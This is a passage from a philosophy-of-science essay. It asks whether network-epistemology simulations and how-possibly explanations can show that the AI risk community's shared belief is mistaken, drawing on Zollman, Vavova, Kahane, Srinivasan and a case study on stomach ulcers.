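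Later philosophers often used Dray's phrase for Hempel's concept, and Verreault-Julien traces much of the confusion in the field to this. These philosophers treated a how-possibly explanation as an unfinished how-actually explanation. Robert Brandon, writing about evolutionary biology in 1990, put the two on one scale and distinguished them by how much evidence each had. David Resnik agreed in 1991 that the difference was one of degree, and thought how-possibly explanations were useful mainly because they help scientists develop better theories. If Brandon and Resnik are right, a network explanation of belief in AI risk is near the bottom of the scale, and ordinary evidence could move it up.

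Patrick Forber objected in 2010 that Brandon's examples were only tentative how-actually explanations. He argued that real how-possibly explanations answer different questions. A global one addresses whether some process could produce a certain kind of change in an idealised population. A local one addresses whether a known process could have produced an observed outcome, given what biologists know about the real population. A how-actually explanation gives the exact reason the outcome occurred.

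By this classification, Zollman's rings and fully connected groups provide a global explanation. A local explanation of AI risk belief would start from facts about the actual community, such as its size and who talks to whom, and show how a known process could have produced the present agreement. Nobody seems to have published one, though the search for one was not exhaustive.

The distinction is not always neat. Alisa Bokulich studied models of the tiger bush, vegetation that grows in stripes, and found in 2014 that scientists can mix global and local constraints, depending on how abstractly they describe the pattern. She also argued that a highly idealised model may come closer to the actual explanation than one with more concrete causal detail. So the simplicity of Zollman's doctors is not by itself a reason to dismiss them, and adding realistic detail to a simulation of AI researchers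 would not automatically make it more accurate.

Brandon shares a common worry that how-possibly explanations may be mere just-so stories, like Rudyard Kipling's tales for children. Kipling's camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!" too often. The story has the form of an explanation, and the hump follows from its premises, so Hempel's definition of a potential explanation is too loose to exclude it. A tale about a clique of programmers who frightened one another into believing in doom could meet the same definition. Forber, who is less troubled, calls his own local explanations just-so stories and accepts them as long as people recognise them as such.

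### Possibly, p because q

Verreault-Julien tries to keep what is right in both traditions. He separates the form of an explanation from the match between the explanation and the world. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", where p is the thing to explain and q is whatever explains it. A how-possibly explanation has the form:

possibly (p because q)

"Possibly" applies to the whole claim, and whoever makes it has to say what kind of possibility they mean. Logic alone rules out very little, and the laws of nature rule out more. Those laws allow a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, even if none exists, but not a uranium sphere of that size, because a chain reaction would start before it grew so large. Scientists are usually interested in causal possibility, meaning whether q could bring about p.

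If p happened because of q, then trivially p could have happened because of q. The reverse doesn't hold, because the possibility claim can be true even if p never happened, or if p and q both happened but were unrelated. But it does require that p and q each be possible in the relevant sense. Young-earth creationists say that a flood carved the Grand Canyon. Verreault-Julien regards such a flood as causally impossible, so their story fails even as a how-possibly explanation. The grumpy camel explanation fails for the same reason.

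A how-possibly explanation is a complete claim and can have all the evidence it needs. Verreault-Julien's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Each household on a grid wants only to avoid being in a small minority among its neighbours, and moves if it is. Sharply segregated areas form even though no household wanted them. The model supports the claim that mild preferences could segregate a city. We can be sure of that without any evidence that mild preferences segregated a particular city, and even with good evidence that something else did.

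The same gap separates the first premise of the network argument from the third. More and better simulations could establish beyond doubt that certain networks can produce false consensus. That would remove one objection to the claim that a network produced the AI risk consensus, but someone who already accepted that groups can go wrong in this way would learn nothing about the researchers who share that consensus. Verreault-Julien observes that a person who asks why the financial crisis of 2007–08 happened will not be satisfied to hear that bankers' greed possibly caused it. Similarly, a person who asks why so many researchers in Berkeley fear AI will not be satisfied to hear that their friendships possibly caused it.

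The accounts differ on how much of an explanation must be true of the actual world, and so on how much a critic of AI risk belief would still have to show.

| Account | What must actually be so | What a network story about AI risk belief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Dray | A condition that the event could not have happened without | A real feature of the community that was necessary for its error |
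| Hempel (potential explanation) | Nothing | Premises from which the error would follow |
| Brandon | The general mechanism | A process that really does mislead groups |
| Forber, global | Nothing | A process that could mislead an idealised group |
| Forber, local | The outcome and the general mechanism | The real error, and a process that really does mislead groups |
| Verreault-Julien | Nothing, but cause and outcome must both be possible | A stated kind of possibility and evidence for it |

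Verreault-Julien sees models as evidence for explanations, not as explanations themselves. A model can support "possibly (p because q)" or "p because q", depending on how well it connects with the world. He uses this distinction to answer an objection from Raphael van Riel, who noted that many successful models describe impossible things. For example, physicists model water both as a collection of particles and as a continuous medium, and it can't be both. Van Riel asked how a model can show what is possible if its contents are impossible.

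Verreault-Julien replies that the possibility claim is about the world, not the contents of the model. No real doctor has Tess's flawless arithmetic or starts with a credence that a computer drew at random. The claim is that real people could go wrong for the same reason as she and her colleagues did. He grants that more extreme idealisations may make a model weaker evidence for such claims. Models can also be evidence that something is impossible, as when someone models a perpetual motion machine with the actual laws of physics and learns why it can't run.

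### Might have and could have

In 2021, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien distinguished two senses in which a how-possibly explanation can be possible. It is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out. It is objectively possible if things could happen that way, whether or not they did. Suppose a woman has lost her keys and says that they might be in the car. This is epistemically possible if nothing she knows rules it out. After she finds them in her coat, it is no longer epistemically possible, but it is still objectively possible because she could have left them in the car.

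A model that the economist Paul Krugman published in 1991 illustrates the difference between objective and epistemic possibility. In the model, firms save money by producing in one place and want to be near their customers, while workers move to where the firms are. Manufacturing can therefore gather in one of two regions that began exactly alike. If the reasoning carries over to real economies, it is objectively possible for industry to concentrate without any natural advantage. It may also be epistemically possible that this process explains a particular industrial district. If a historian discovered that the factories had settled there for the coal, that explanation would no longer be epistemically possible, but it would still be objectively possible for industry to concentrate in this way.

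The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied games in which each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other. When the same players meet repeatedly, someone who begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move can do well, so cooperation can survive among people who care only about themselves. Axelrod used this to explain why soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire during the First World War. Historians could reject this explanation and still accept that selfish players can sustain cooperation.

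"The network might have misled the AI risk community" can be an objective or an epistemic claim. As an objective claim, it means that people like those in the community, with similar connections, could come to agree on something false. This needs evidence about how people and networks behave, such as the simulations and, more weakly, the laboratory experiments. As an epistemic claim, it means that nothing anyone knows rules out that the network did mislead the community, which can be true without any evidence that it did.

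### The less we know, the more is possible

Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, draws a paradox from this. Knowledge rules out epistemic possibilities, so the less we know, the more explanations count as possible. If such explanations are valuable simply because they are possible, then ignorance creates value.

His example is the rare blood clots that appeared in some people after they received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. A haematologist at the time listed several possible causes, including the viral vector that carries the vaccine into cells, an additive and the production process, and said she did not know which was responsible. Later evidence pointed to the vector. A layperson could have ruled out even fewer causes, and so would have had more epistemically possible explanations, but it would be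 odd to call the layperson's list more valuable.

The network explanation of AI risk belief is possible in this weak sense. Suppose we don't know whether members of the AI risk community are densely connected, whether they mostly pass on verdicts rather than evidence, or whether evidence against their view would reach them. Each of the three could be true or false, so the community could be any of eight kinds. A false consensus would be quite likely in some of these and surprising in others. Someone who has measured nothing can tell a story to fit any of the eight. Measuring one of the three would cut the number to four, and measuring all three would leave one.

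The availability of a network story therefore should not count against the belief. The same ignorance also allows for stories that favour the believers, such as one in which the network quickly spread a sound argument to people who could judge it.

Verreault-Julien is mainly concerned with another source of ignorance, the model itself. He cites an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A simulation may similarly reproduce a phenomenon because of some artefact of the computation, and a researcher who doesn't understand why it gave that result may credit the wrong cause. This is much less of a problem for Zollman's model, because a few lines of arithmetic can explain its failures. The ignorance that matters here is about the community, and understanding the model better can't reduce it.

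He does allow that a possible explanation may be worth pursuing before anyone can justify it. For example, a neural network's output might lead biologists to investigate whether tigers are orange because their prey cannot tell orange from green. The network hypothesis about belief in AI risk may well be worth pursuing too. That would be a reason to measure the social network, but not to change one's mind about AI in the meantime.

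### Three grades of explanation

Šešelja refines the distinction between possible and actual explanations into three grades for agent-based models. An explanation's grade depends on what we know about the conditions under which q would bring about p, such as the size of the group or how its members choose what to work on.

- In an epistemically opaque how-possibly explanation, p could happen because of q under some conditions, but we may not know what those conditions are.
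- In a causal how-possibly explanation, we know the conditions. We may not know whether they hold in a given real case, or we may know that they don't.
- In a how-actually explanation, we know the conditions and know that they hold in the case at hand.

(Her use of "opaque" differs from Verreault-Julien's. She means that the conditions are unclear, while he means that nobody understands the process that produced the result.)

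At first, a simple model usually supports only the lowest grade of how-possibly explanation. According to Šešelja, Zollman's original simulations showed only that it is logically possible for a scientific community to abandon the better of two hypotheses too early because information flows too freely. Later robustness tests allowed her to make the stronger claim that this is causally possible under certain conditions. The inquiry must be difficult, and nothing else, such as firm prior opinions or a habit of sticking with one's own theory, may be preserving a variety of approaches. People who pursue one hypothesis must also learn nothing about its rivals while doing so. Šešelja adds that there may be further conditions that nobody has found yet.

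With such a list, a critic at least knows what she would have to check. The question of AI risk is difficult, so the first condition is probably met. The second looks doubtful, because the community has firm and differing opinions. Its best-known estimates are as far apart as Ord's and Yudkowsky's, though its members may disagree less about whether the danger is serious at all. The third is doubtful too, because researchers who expect a catastrophe spend much of their time working on the same AI systems as researchers who don't, and could find evidence for either view.

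These are impressions rather than measurements, and they suggest only that nobody should assume the conditions hold because the community is close-knit. A different mechanism, such as the repeated counting of verdicts in Assaad's simulations, would require its own conditions, and critics might do better to start with that mechanism.

Showing that a community met every condition would not establish a how-actually explanation of its views. Zollman's model involves chance, and its fully connected groups met all the conditions but still found the better option in most runs. A critic who had confirmed each item on Šešelja's list would know that the community was exposed to this kind of error. To establish a how-actually explanation, she would also need evidence that the community had made the error, and had made it for this reason.

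### What unvalidated models are worth

Validation means checking a model's mechanism, inputs and outputs against the real system it is meant to represent. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from unvalidated models, which include most simulations of scientific communities.

In a 2018 section headed "Possibility is not enough", Frey and Šešelja borrowed a caricature from the economist Paul Pfleiderer. It is a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, job loss and every other "distortion". In this model alcohol gives people a pleasant buzz and does no harm, so the best policy is to drink every waking hour. The model describes a kind of possibility, but we learn almost nothing about alcohol from it.

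Frey and Šešelja objected that the drinking model changes so many things at once that nobody can use it to work out what would happen if one of them were different. They did not object to unrealistic models as such, since a model of something that never happened can be very informative. A simulation in which everyone is biased, for instance, might reveal what bias contributes. Their remedy was robustness analysis, which replaces a model's implausible assumptions with ones that suit the context of interest. If the result disappears, the model is uninformative about that context. They thought that simulations of science had only exploratory value until they had passed such tests, and that calling the results how-possibly explanations did not add to that value.

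They had reason to worry about how people would use the models. The philosopher K. Brad Wray cited Zollman's results when he wrote that full communication among scientists would be harmful. Michael Strevens cited them in suggesting that scientists might do better not to learn too much about what their colleagues believe. Both drew conclusions about real science from a result about a few simulated agents, though Strevens was much more cautious. The network argument against belief in AI risk makes the same kind of inference, but about a single community.

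According to Šešelja, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman took the other side in a 2021 paper, arguing that some uses of a model do not require validation. To illustrate that a certain kind of event is possible, a modeller can defend her assumptions with arguments for their plausibility and with simplified historical cases. They recommend that philosophers use simulations where they would otherwise use thought experiments. Someone who imagines how a group of scientists would behave is also running a model, but in her head, where nobody can inspect or test it. Few people can work out in their heads what ten agents will believe after a hundred rounds of exchanging results. A person who rejects Zollman's simulation because it lacks data is using a vaguer model if she relies instead on her own sense that clever people who talk to each other will get things right.

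N. Emrah Aydinonat, Samuli Reijula and Petri Ylikoski suggest judging a model by the argument in which someone uses it. A single model seldom settles much, but later models in the same family can strengthen the argument or reveal its limits by changing one assumption at a time. Zollman's model now belongs to a large family that bears on the claim that more communication always helps scientists, and hardly anyone who has followed the work could still believe that claim. But none of these models represents the AI risk community, so the family lacks the models that matter for the argument that this community has gone wrong.

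Pesonen (2024), in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, moves further away from treating the models as predictive. Pesonen argues that people who work with a simple model gradually learn to think with it. They come to see what will happen in similar situations without running the program, much as a chess player sees a threat without calculating every move. Because the model is simple, people who have never programmed can also learn the concepts it provides. An accurate but intricate simulation would be worse for teaching those concepts.

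Pesonen also warns that these models are rarely tested against actual data, and that a successful one can captivate a whole research community, which then builds its next theories around it. The danger is probably greater outside the field. A reader who has just learned how a dense network can spread a mistake is likely to notice dense networks everywhere, and to feel that she has explained the beliefs of any close group she already distrusts, when she only has a good question to ask about that group.

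The dispute matters less for AI risk than it first appears to. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman exempt models from validation for purposes such as showing that something is possible, but not for showing that a particular community holds a particular belief because of its network. Frey and Šešelja would require validation for that claim, and so would nearly anyone else. The two camps disagree about the value of the network argument's first premise, but neither offers a way to establish the third without evidence about the community.

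### What the model refutes

Šešelja herself later found more value in unvalidated models. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, she describes Zollman's model as a proof of possibility that belongs to theoretical debates about scientific rationality. These debates concern what follows from being rational, and a simulation can contribute to them without representing any actual laboratory.

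Schelling's model showed that cities can become segregated without strong prejudice, which, as Grüne-Yanoff has pointed out, people had doubted, though they already knew that cities can be segregated. Similarly, the doctors in Zollman's model sometimes all give up the better drug, even though none of them lies, reasons badly or keeps evidence back. Everyone knew that experts are sometimes wrong together, but it was natural to suppose that somebody must have done one of these things.

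A single possible case of false consensus refutes the claim that honest, able people who share their evidence cannot all be wrong, however rare such cases are. Idealisation weakens the model as a description of real communities, but it does little harm here and even some good, because an objector can't reply that real experts are more honest than the model's agents or better at arithmetic. She can still reply that real experts have other protections, such as a reluctance to drop a theory after one bad result. But then she has conceded that honesty, ability and open sharing are not enough, and she has to explain what else keeps the group from settling on a false view.

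Believers in AI risk therefore can't dismiss the suggestion that they are all mistaken by saying it would make them all liars or fools. Sceptics can't defend themselves that way either, since most of the academics who dismissed AI risk were presumably also honest and able. Believers can still argue that such shared errors are uncommon, as they were in Zollman's simulations.

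## Why does a possible route to error not show that a belief is false?

In each of the simulations described so far, the modeller decided in advance which answer was right. O'Connor and Weatherall named the options accordingly in their version of the Bala-Goyal model, where A is "All right" and B is "Better". Zollman's doctors were wrong to give up drug B only because he had set its cure rate above 50%. If he had set it below 50%, they would have been right to give it up, and the simulation would still have ended with everyone prescribing A.

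Modelers decide which belief is false before they run the model, so its output can't show that a belief is false. Someone simulating an AI risk community would first have to enter whether advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and could enter either answer. If the run ended in a false consensus, we would learn how such a community might go wrong, but not whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Suppose you know only that one of Zollman's simulations ended with ten fully connected doctors all prescribing drug A, and you have to guess whether A is the better drug. His groups always settle on A when it is better, and on the hard problem they settle on it in about 11% of runs when it is worse. If A was equally likely to be better or worse to begin with, the chance that it is better is 1/(1 + 0.11), or about 90%. So agreement in this model is rather good evidence of the truth, although the model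 is famous for showing that agreement can be mistaken.

### The genetic fallacy

Treating a claim as false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished between how someone discovers a theory and whether the theory is well supported. He made this distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul, after the Nazis had come to power and he had lost his post in Berlin. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, which seems to have given him a pressing reason to make the distinction.

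Still, a belief's origin sometimes seems to matter. The ancient poet Xenophanes remarked that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. A Greek who accepted this might reasonably have become less sure that the gods looked human, though it doesn't prove that they didn't.

When the man who dreamed that a bridge was unsafe remembers the dream, he has what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which takes away his reason for the belief. If an engineer tested the girders and found them sound, the man would have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. A network explanation of belief in AI risk can only undermine the belief, so it is not evidence that the belief is false.

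Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. But every belief has some off-track causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, and that is no reason to doubt relativity. Even to undermine a belief, an off-track process has to explain it so fully that nothing that tracks the truth helps explain it.

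Kahane's main example is a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx might then have looked for good reasons for his view, found some, and gone on believing it because of them. Similarly, a researcher may have started worrying about AI because her housemates did. To debunk her present belief, a critic would have to show that she still holds it because of her housemates.

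Kahane also complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences often propose a surprising cause for some view, come to treat the proposal as established, and then treat the view as discredited. Simulations make this habit more tempting, since the rigour of the mathematics can make the claim about the real community seem rigorous too.

### When an origin should worry us

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory is both a cause of his belief and a reason for it. Someone who says "You just believe that because you live in Berkeley" is pointing to a cause that is not a reason. The question is whether learning of such a cause should make the believer less confident.

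In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by virtue of meaning and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably would not have if he had gone to Harvard.

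Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that such discoveries matter when they make error probable, not when they merely remind us that error is possible. She imagines you reading data in an experiment on whether pets help chronically ill patients. You find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that a video they showed you beforehand contained hidden cues for half the participants, all of whom read the data as the cues suggested. They can't tell you which half you were in.

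You should now be less confident, even if you were in fact in the other half. You can't answer the worry by saying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky enough to escape the cues. The experimenter can go on trusting her own reading because, although someone could have primed her too, she has no evidence that anyone did.

Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter principle that people must revise a belief unless they can show independently that they are reliable. That principle would require them to revise almost all their beliefs, because nobody can prove independently that they aren't a brain in a vat.

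By Vavova's standard, Zollman's simulations are like being told that hidden cues exist. To have something like the experimenters' letter, a believer in AI risk would need evidence that her own community had a substantial chance of going wrong.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the believer then has a reason to inquire further. That may be the right response for many people who learned about AI risk from friends.

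### What a consensus is worth

An outsider who can't judge the arguments has to ask how likely the experts would be to agree if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose she gives the claim a probability of 0.2 before she hears what the experts think. Suppose also that they would have a 0.9 chance of reaching a consensus on it if it were true. If f is the chance that they would reach the same consensus if it were false, then by Bayes' rule

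probability of the claim, given the consensus = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

| Chance of consensus if the claim is false (f) | Factor by which consensus multiplies the odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

A how-possibly model shows only that f is above zero. That is true in every row of the table, and it would also be true if f were 0.001, which would give the claim a probability of 0.996. People disagree about which row describes the AI risk community, and simulations of doctors can't settle that.

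When f is 0.9, the debunking succeeds completely. The experts were as likely to agree on the claim if it was false as if it was true, so their agreement is not evidence either way, and the outsider's probability returns to 0.2. Their agreement would count against the claim only if they were more likely to agree on it when it was false. Even if they were certain to agree on a false claim, her probability would fall only to 0.18.

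Her direct evidence would remain as well. If she has read about an experiment whose result is three times as likely if the claim is true, she should be at 0.43 without any help from the experts. If the result is three times as likely if the claim is false, she should be at 0.08, and it is the experiment that has taken her below her starting point. (When the experts' agreement is worth something, she can't simply multiply the two factors together, since the experts may have agreed because of that same experiment.)

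The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and much of the disagreement about AI risk may come from different starting probabilities. Someone who starts at 0.01 will still be at 0.01 after a complete debunking. She may well say that the belief is false, but she thought so before she knew anything about the network. Even if the experts' agreement had multiplied the odds by 18, it would have raised her probability only to 0.15.

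A much simpler reason than Zollman's to suspect a high f here is that people who find AI risk implausible seldom join organisations devoted to reducing it. The members would therefore largely agree on the danger whether or not it was real. We don't count agreement within an astrological society as evidence for astrology, and an outsider should likewise discount agreement inside the AI safety community, even if its members never speak to one another. This reason doesn't apply to people who reached the same view outside the community.

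### People who have weighed the arguments

An insider who has studied the arguments doesn't need the number of believers as evidence, so she loses little if that evidence turns out to be worthless. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit on a similar case. Most people would rather have a great pain in the past than a smaller one in the future, and this attitude has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Parfit thought the explanation left open whether the attitude is justified, and undermined only the inference that it must be justified because everyone has it. If the same goes for networks, a network explanation of belief in AI risk would remove the argument from agreement but leave the other arguments unaffected.

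Kahane thinks this is too weak. Some beliefs rest only on an intuition, and if someone debunks the intuition, nothing is left to support them. He has moral beliefs in mind, but the case for AI risk also contains some steps that depend on judgement, along with others that anyone can check. Someone working alone could confirm that certain systems have learned to pursue badly specified rewards. The likelihood that a far more capable system would have goals that conflict with human flourishing is harder to judge, and two people who have read the same papers may estimate it very differently.

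The debunker can reasonably reply that although the insider did weigh the arguments, the network shaped how she weighed them. She first read them among people who found them convincing, and she may have heard each objection from someone who already had an answer to it. She can't defend her belief by saying that she has read the papers, just as the subject in Vavova's experiment can't defend herself by saying that she has read the data.

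How much confidence the insider should lose depends on how likely the distortion is. Suppose she first gives the claim a probability of 0.2, then judges that the arguments favour it by ten to one, which takes her to 0.71. She then decides there is a 50% chance that her circle has distorted her judgement so badly that her verdict on the arguments is worthless. Her probability should be 0.2 if it has and 0.71 if it hasn't, which averages to about 0.46. If the chance of distortion were 10%, the average would be about 0.66. The debunker needs some evidence for a figure like 50%, and the mere possibility that networks affect judgement is not evidence for it.

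Srinivasan doubts that anyone can find such evidence without begging the question. She imagines a critic who says she is a feminist only because of her education. She would answer that she reached her views by reflecting on women's experiences, with some help from feminist theory, and not by believing whatever she was taught. The critic would reply that only someone who was already a feminist would trust that method. Similarly, a believer in AI risk will say that she formed her view by reading technical arguments, while her critic will say that she formed it by listening to her friends. Both descriptions may be accurate, and Srinivasan sees no neutral way to decide which matters for judging whether the belief is reliable.

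Vavova's independence requirement may offer a way to assess the believer's judgment without assuming that she is right or wrong about AI risk, though it wouldn't settle the matter. She and her critic could both set AI risk aside and ask how well she judges arguments on other subjects, especially when her friends have strong opinions about them.

A debunking argument may also apply to itself. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) raises this problem for a broader scepticism that rejects philosophical judgements because they depend on culture and training. Any plausible argument for this scepticism needs a premise about what knowledge requires, and people's opinions on that presumably depend on their culture and training too.

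The network argument has a similar difficulty, because network epistemology is itself a small field. Justin Bruner alone co-wrote four papers that a network debunker might well cite, one with Rosenstock and O'Connor, one with Weatherall and O'Connor, and two with Bennett Holman. This is not a reason to reject the models, since anyone who doubts Zollman's results can rerun the simulation, as Rosenstock and her colleagues did. But believers in AI risk can make the same defence of any parts of their case that outsiders can check.

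An insider who keeps her belief does have to accept that she was lucky to meet people who introduced her to the right arguments. Srinivasan points out that this kind of luck is common. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, thought that nature showed evidence of a designer, and people born later are lucky to know better. We can easily accept that we were luckier than Paley because we can be confident that he would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. A believer in AI risk can claim the same kind of luck more comfortably if capable people from elsewhere tend to be persuaded once they see the arguments.

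### Sceptics have networks too

A debunking argument can apply to both sides of a dispute, as Kahane notes. The academics who dismissed AI risk as fringe also valued their colleagues' good opinion and learned from one another which ideas to take seriously. If coming from a close community is enough to discredit a belief, it may also discredit their dismissal of AI risk.

O'Connor and Weatherall describe two camps of this kind in medicine. Physicians disagree about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics and whether much longer courses help. Both camps want to relieve patients' suffering and can read the same articles, yet most mainstream physicians think their opponents are quacks, and their opponents think the mainstream serves industry interests. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, mistrust of this kind is enough to split honest agents into such camps. Both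 camps discount each other's results by the same rule, so an observer can't tell which is right from how it treats the other. The observer would learn more from the randomised trials, in which long courses of antibiotics did not help patients.

Other models describe how people can come to feel safe when they aren't. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer partly by publicising independent studies that suited them. In 1954 their research committee sent a pamphlet promoting such work to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled this strategy by adding policy makers and a propagandist to the Bala-Goyal model. The policy makers do no research, start out doubting that B is better, and each listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist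 sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those in which B did badly. In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse, although every result the policy makers saw was genuine.

For example, suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it ten times per round. By chance, about a quarter of them will see more failures than successes, so the propagandist has about five results to pass on, with an average of three more failures than successes in each. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists will typically hear of about ten extra successes from them and about 16 extra failures from the propagandist, so his odds that B is better fall by more than two-thirds in a single round. If he listened to all 20 scientists as well as the propagandist, his odds would more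 than double. He hears of some failures twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues stopped policy makers from counting the same result twice, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead them.

Companies can also run their own studies and publish only the convenient ones. Splitting the work into tiny studies makes this easier. A company that ran 1,000 trials of B with one patient each could expect about 450 failures to publish. A single study of 1,000 patients would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of making B look worse than A.

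Journalists may do similar damage without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a reporter who, for balance, gave one result for each side in every round, and this made the policy makers slower to accept the better option.

A funder can bias a field without misleading anyone. Doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in the hope of preventing heart attacks, until a large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people or more. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, blame this mostly on the manufacturers' choice of whom to fund. Researchers already disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard studied whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became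 more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The companies funded researchers of the second kind, including Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after he took the money. These researchers published prolifically and rose to positions of influence, and their method became the standard one.

Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 researchers with slightly different methods, some of which made an inferior treatment look better than it was. Industry paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods favoured its product, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. As industry funding increased, the group settled on the better treatment less often, in both dense and sparse networks. Independent grants could make the problem worse if they went to the most productive researchers, because industry had helped make the researchers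 it funded productive.

Sparse networks can be a disadvantage when somebody is spreading biased evidence. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner found that one agent who never stops producing such evidence can keep an honest community from converging on the truth. Weatherall and colleagues report that scientists in this model did best when they were highly connected. So a critic who calls the AI risk community too dense also has to consider whether anyone outside it has an interest in misleading it.

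AI companies are loosely comparable to tobacco companies because they fund a good deal of research on AI and would probably find strict regulation expensive. But the tobacco companies wanted the public to doubt that their product killed people, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. Holman and Bruner's mechanism could also work in the opposite direction. If a philanthropist gives grants mainly to researchers who already expect a catastrophe, those researchers will publish more and train more students, and the field may become too alarmed without anyone being corrupted.

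These models therefore don't favour either side of the argument about AI. Weatherall and colleagues have grounds to say more about tobacco because historians have documents showing that the industry did what the propagandist does in their model. So they reject the label "how-possibly" and call their model "how-potentially", meaning somewhere between possible and actual.

### Some networks may be worse than others

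A critic's best answer to the charge that the argument proves too much is that everyone belongs to some network, but the AI risk community's is worse than most. This answer fits Vavova's principle. In one of her versions of Cohen's story, W. V. Quine at Harvard is extremely charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford is a bore. If Cohen knew this, he could reasonably suspect that Quine's charisma had influenced Harvard's students more than Ayer's had influenced him, without assuming anything about the disputed distinction. Without a difference like this, he should lose confidence, because he considers the two schools equally good and at least one of them must be teaching its students something false.

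A comparison of this kind can take the outsider well below her starting point, which debunking a single group could not do in the earlier example. Suppose she again starts with a probability of 0.2, and finds that one group agrees the claim is true and another agrees it is false. If each group's agreement favours its own view by three to one, and the two groups judged independently, they cancel out and she stays at 0.2. If a critic then shows that the believers' agreement provides no evidence, while the sceptics' still favours their view by three to one, her probability should fall to 0.08. She now has reason to trust the sceptics more than the believers, although the critic has given her no new evidence about AI.

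To make this work, the critic needs a difference that makes errors more likely and that she can establish without first assuming that AI is safe. Insularity is an obvious candidate, and she could measure it for the AI safety community and for a rival such as the AI ethics community. But a measurable difference between networks may not matter much. On Zollman's hard problem, the fully connected group missed the better drug in 11% of runs and the ring in only 3%. Even so, the fully connected group's agreement on the familiar drug would multiply the odds that this drug was better by about nine, compared with about 33 for the ring. The critic would learn more by comparing how often each community has been right about questions that have since been settled, particularly those on which its members agreed early and firmly.

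## Has a network diagnosis of scientific error ever been established?

In one part of biology, researchers have used thousands of claims to compare scientific communities by how often their claims turned out to be right. More often, someone blames a single famous mistake on how the scientists were connected. The best-known diagnosis of this kind, about stomach ulcers, is probably wrong. Two other studies have good data on real networks, but neither used the network to show that anyone was mistaken.

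### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine) mainly by reducing stomach acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, that turned out to be the main cause. According to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses*, the medical profession did not generally accept this until 1994, when the US National Institutes of Health endorsed it. Doctors now agree that the earlier view was mistaken. Frey and Šešelja cite success rates of around 90% for antibiotics and under 30% for antacids.

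The delay is puzzling because researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875. The usual explanation is that the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows tissue clearly but is unsuitable for detecting these bacteria. Zollman made this the main example in his 2010 paper. He thinks the researchers who then gave up on bacteria behaved reasonably, but that Palmer's study was "too influential" and things might have gone better if fewer people had heard of it. His simulated doctors abandon the better drug in much the same way after they all hear about a run of unlucky results.

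Zollman's simulation showed that a misleading result could make researchers change their plans, but he relied on historians for the claim that Palmer's did. He did not measure how many researchers had read Palmer or changed their plans because of him.

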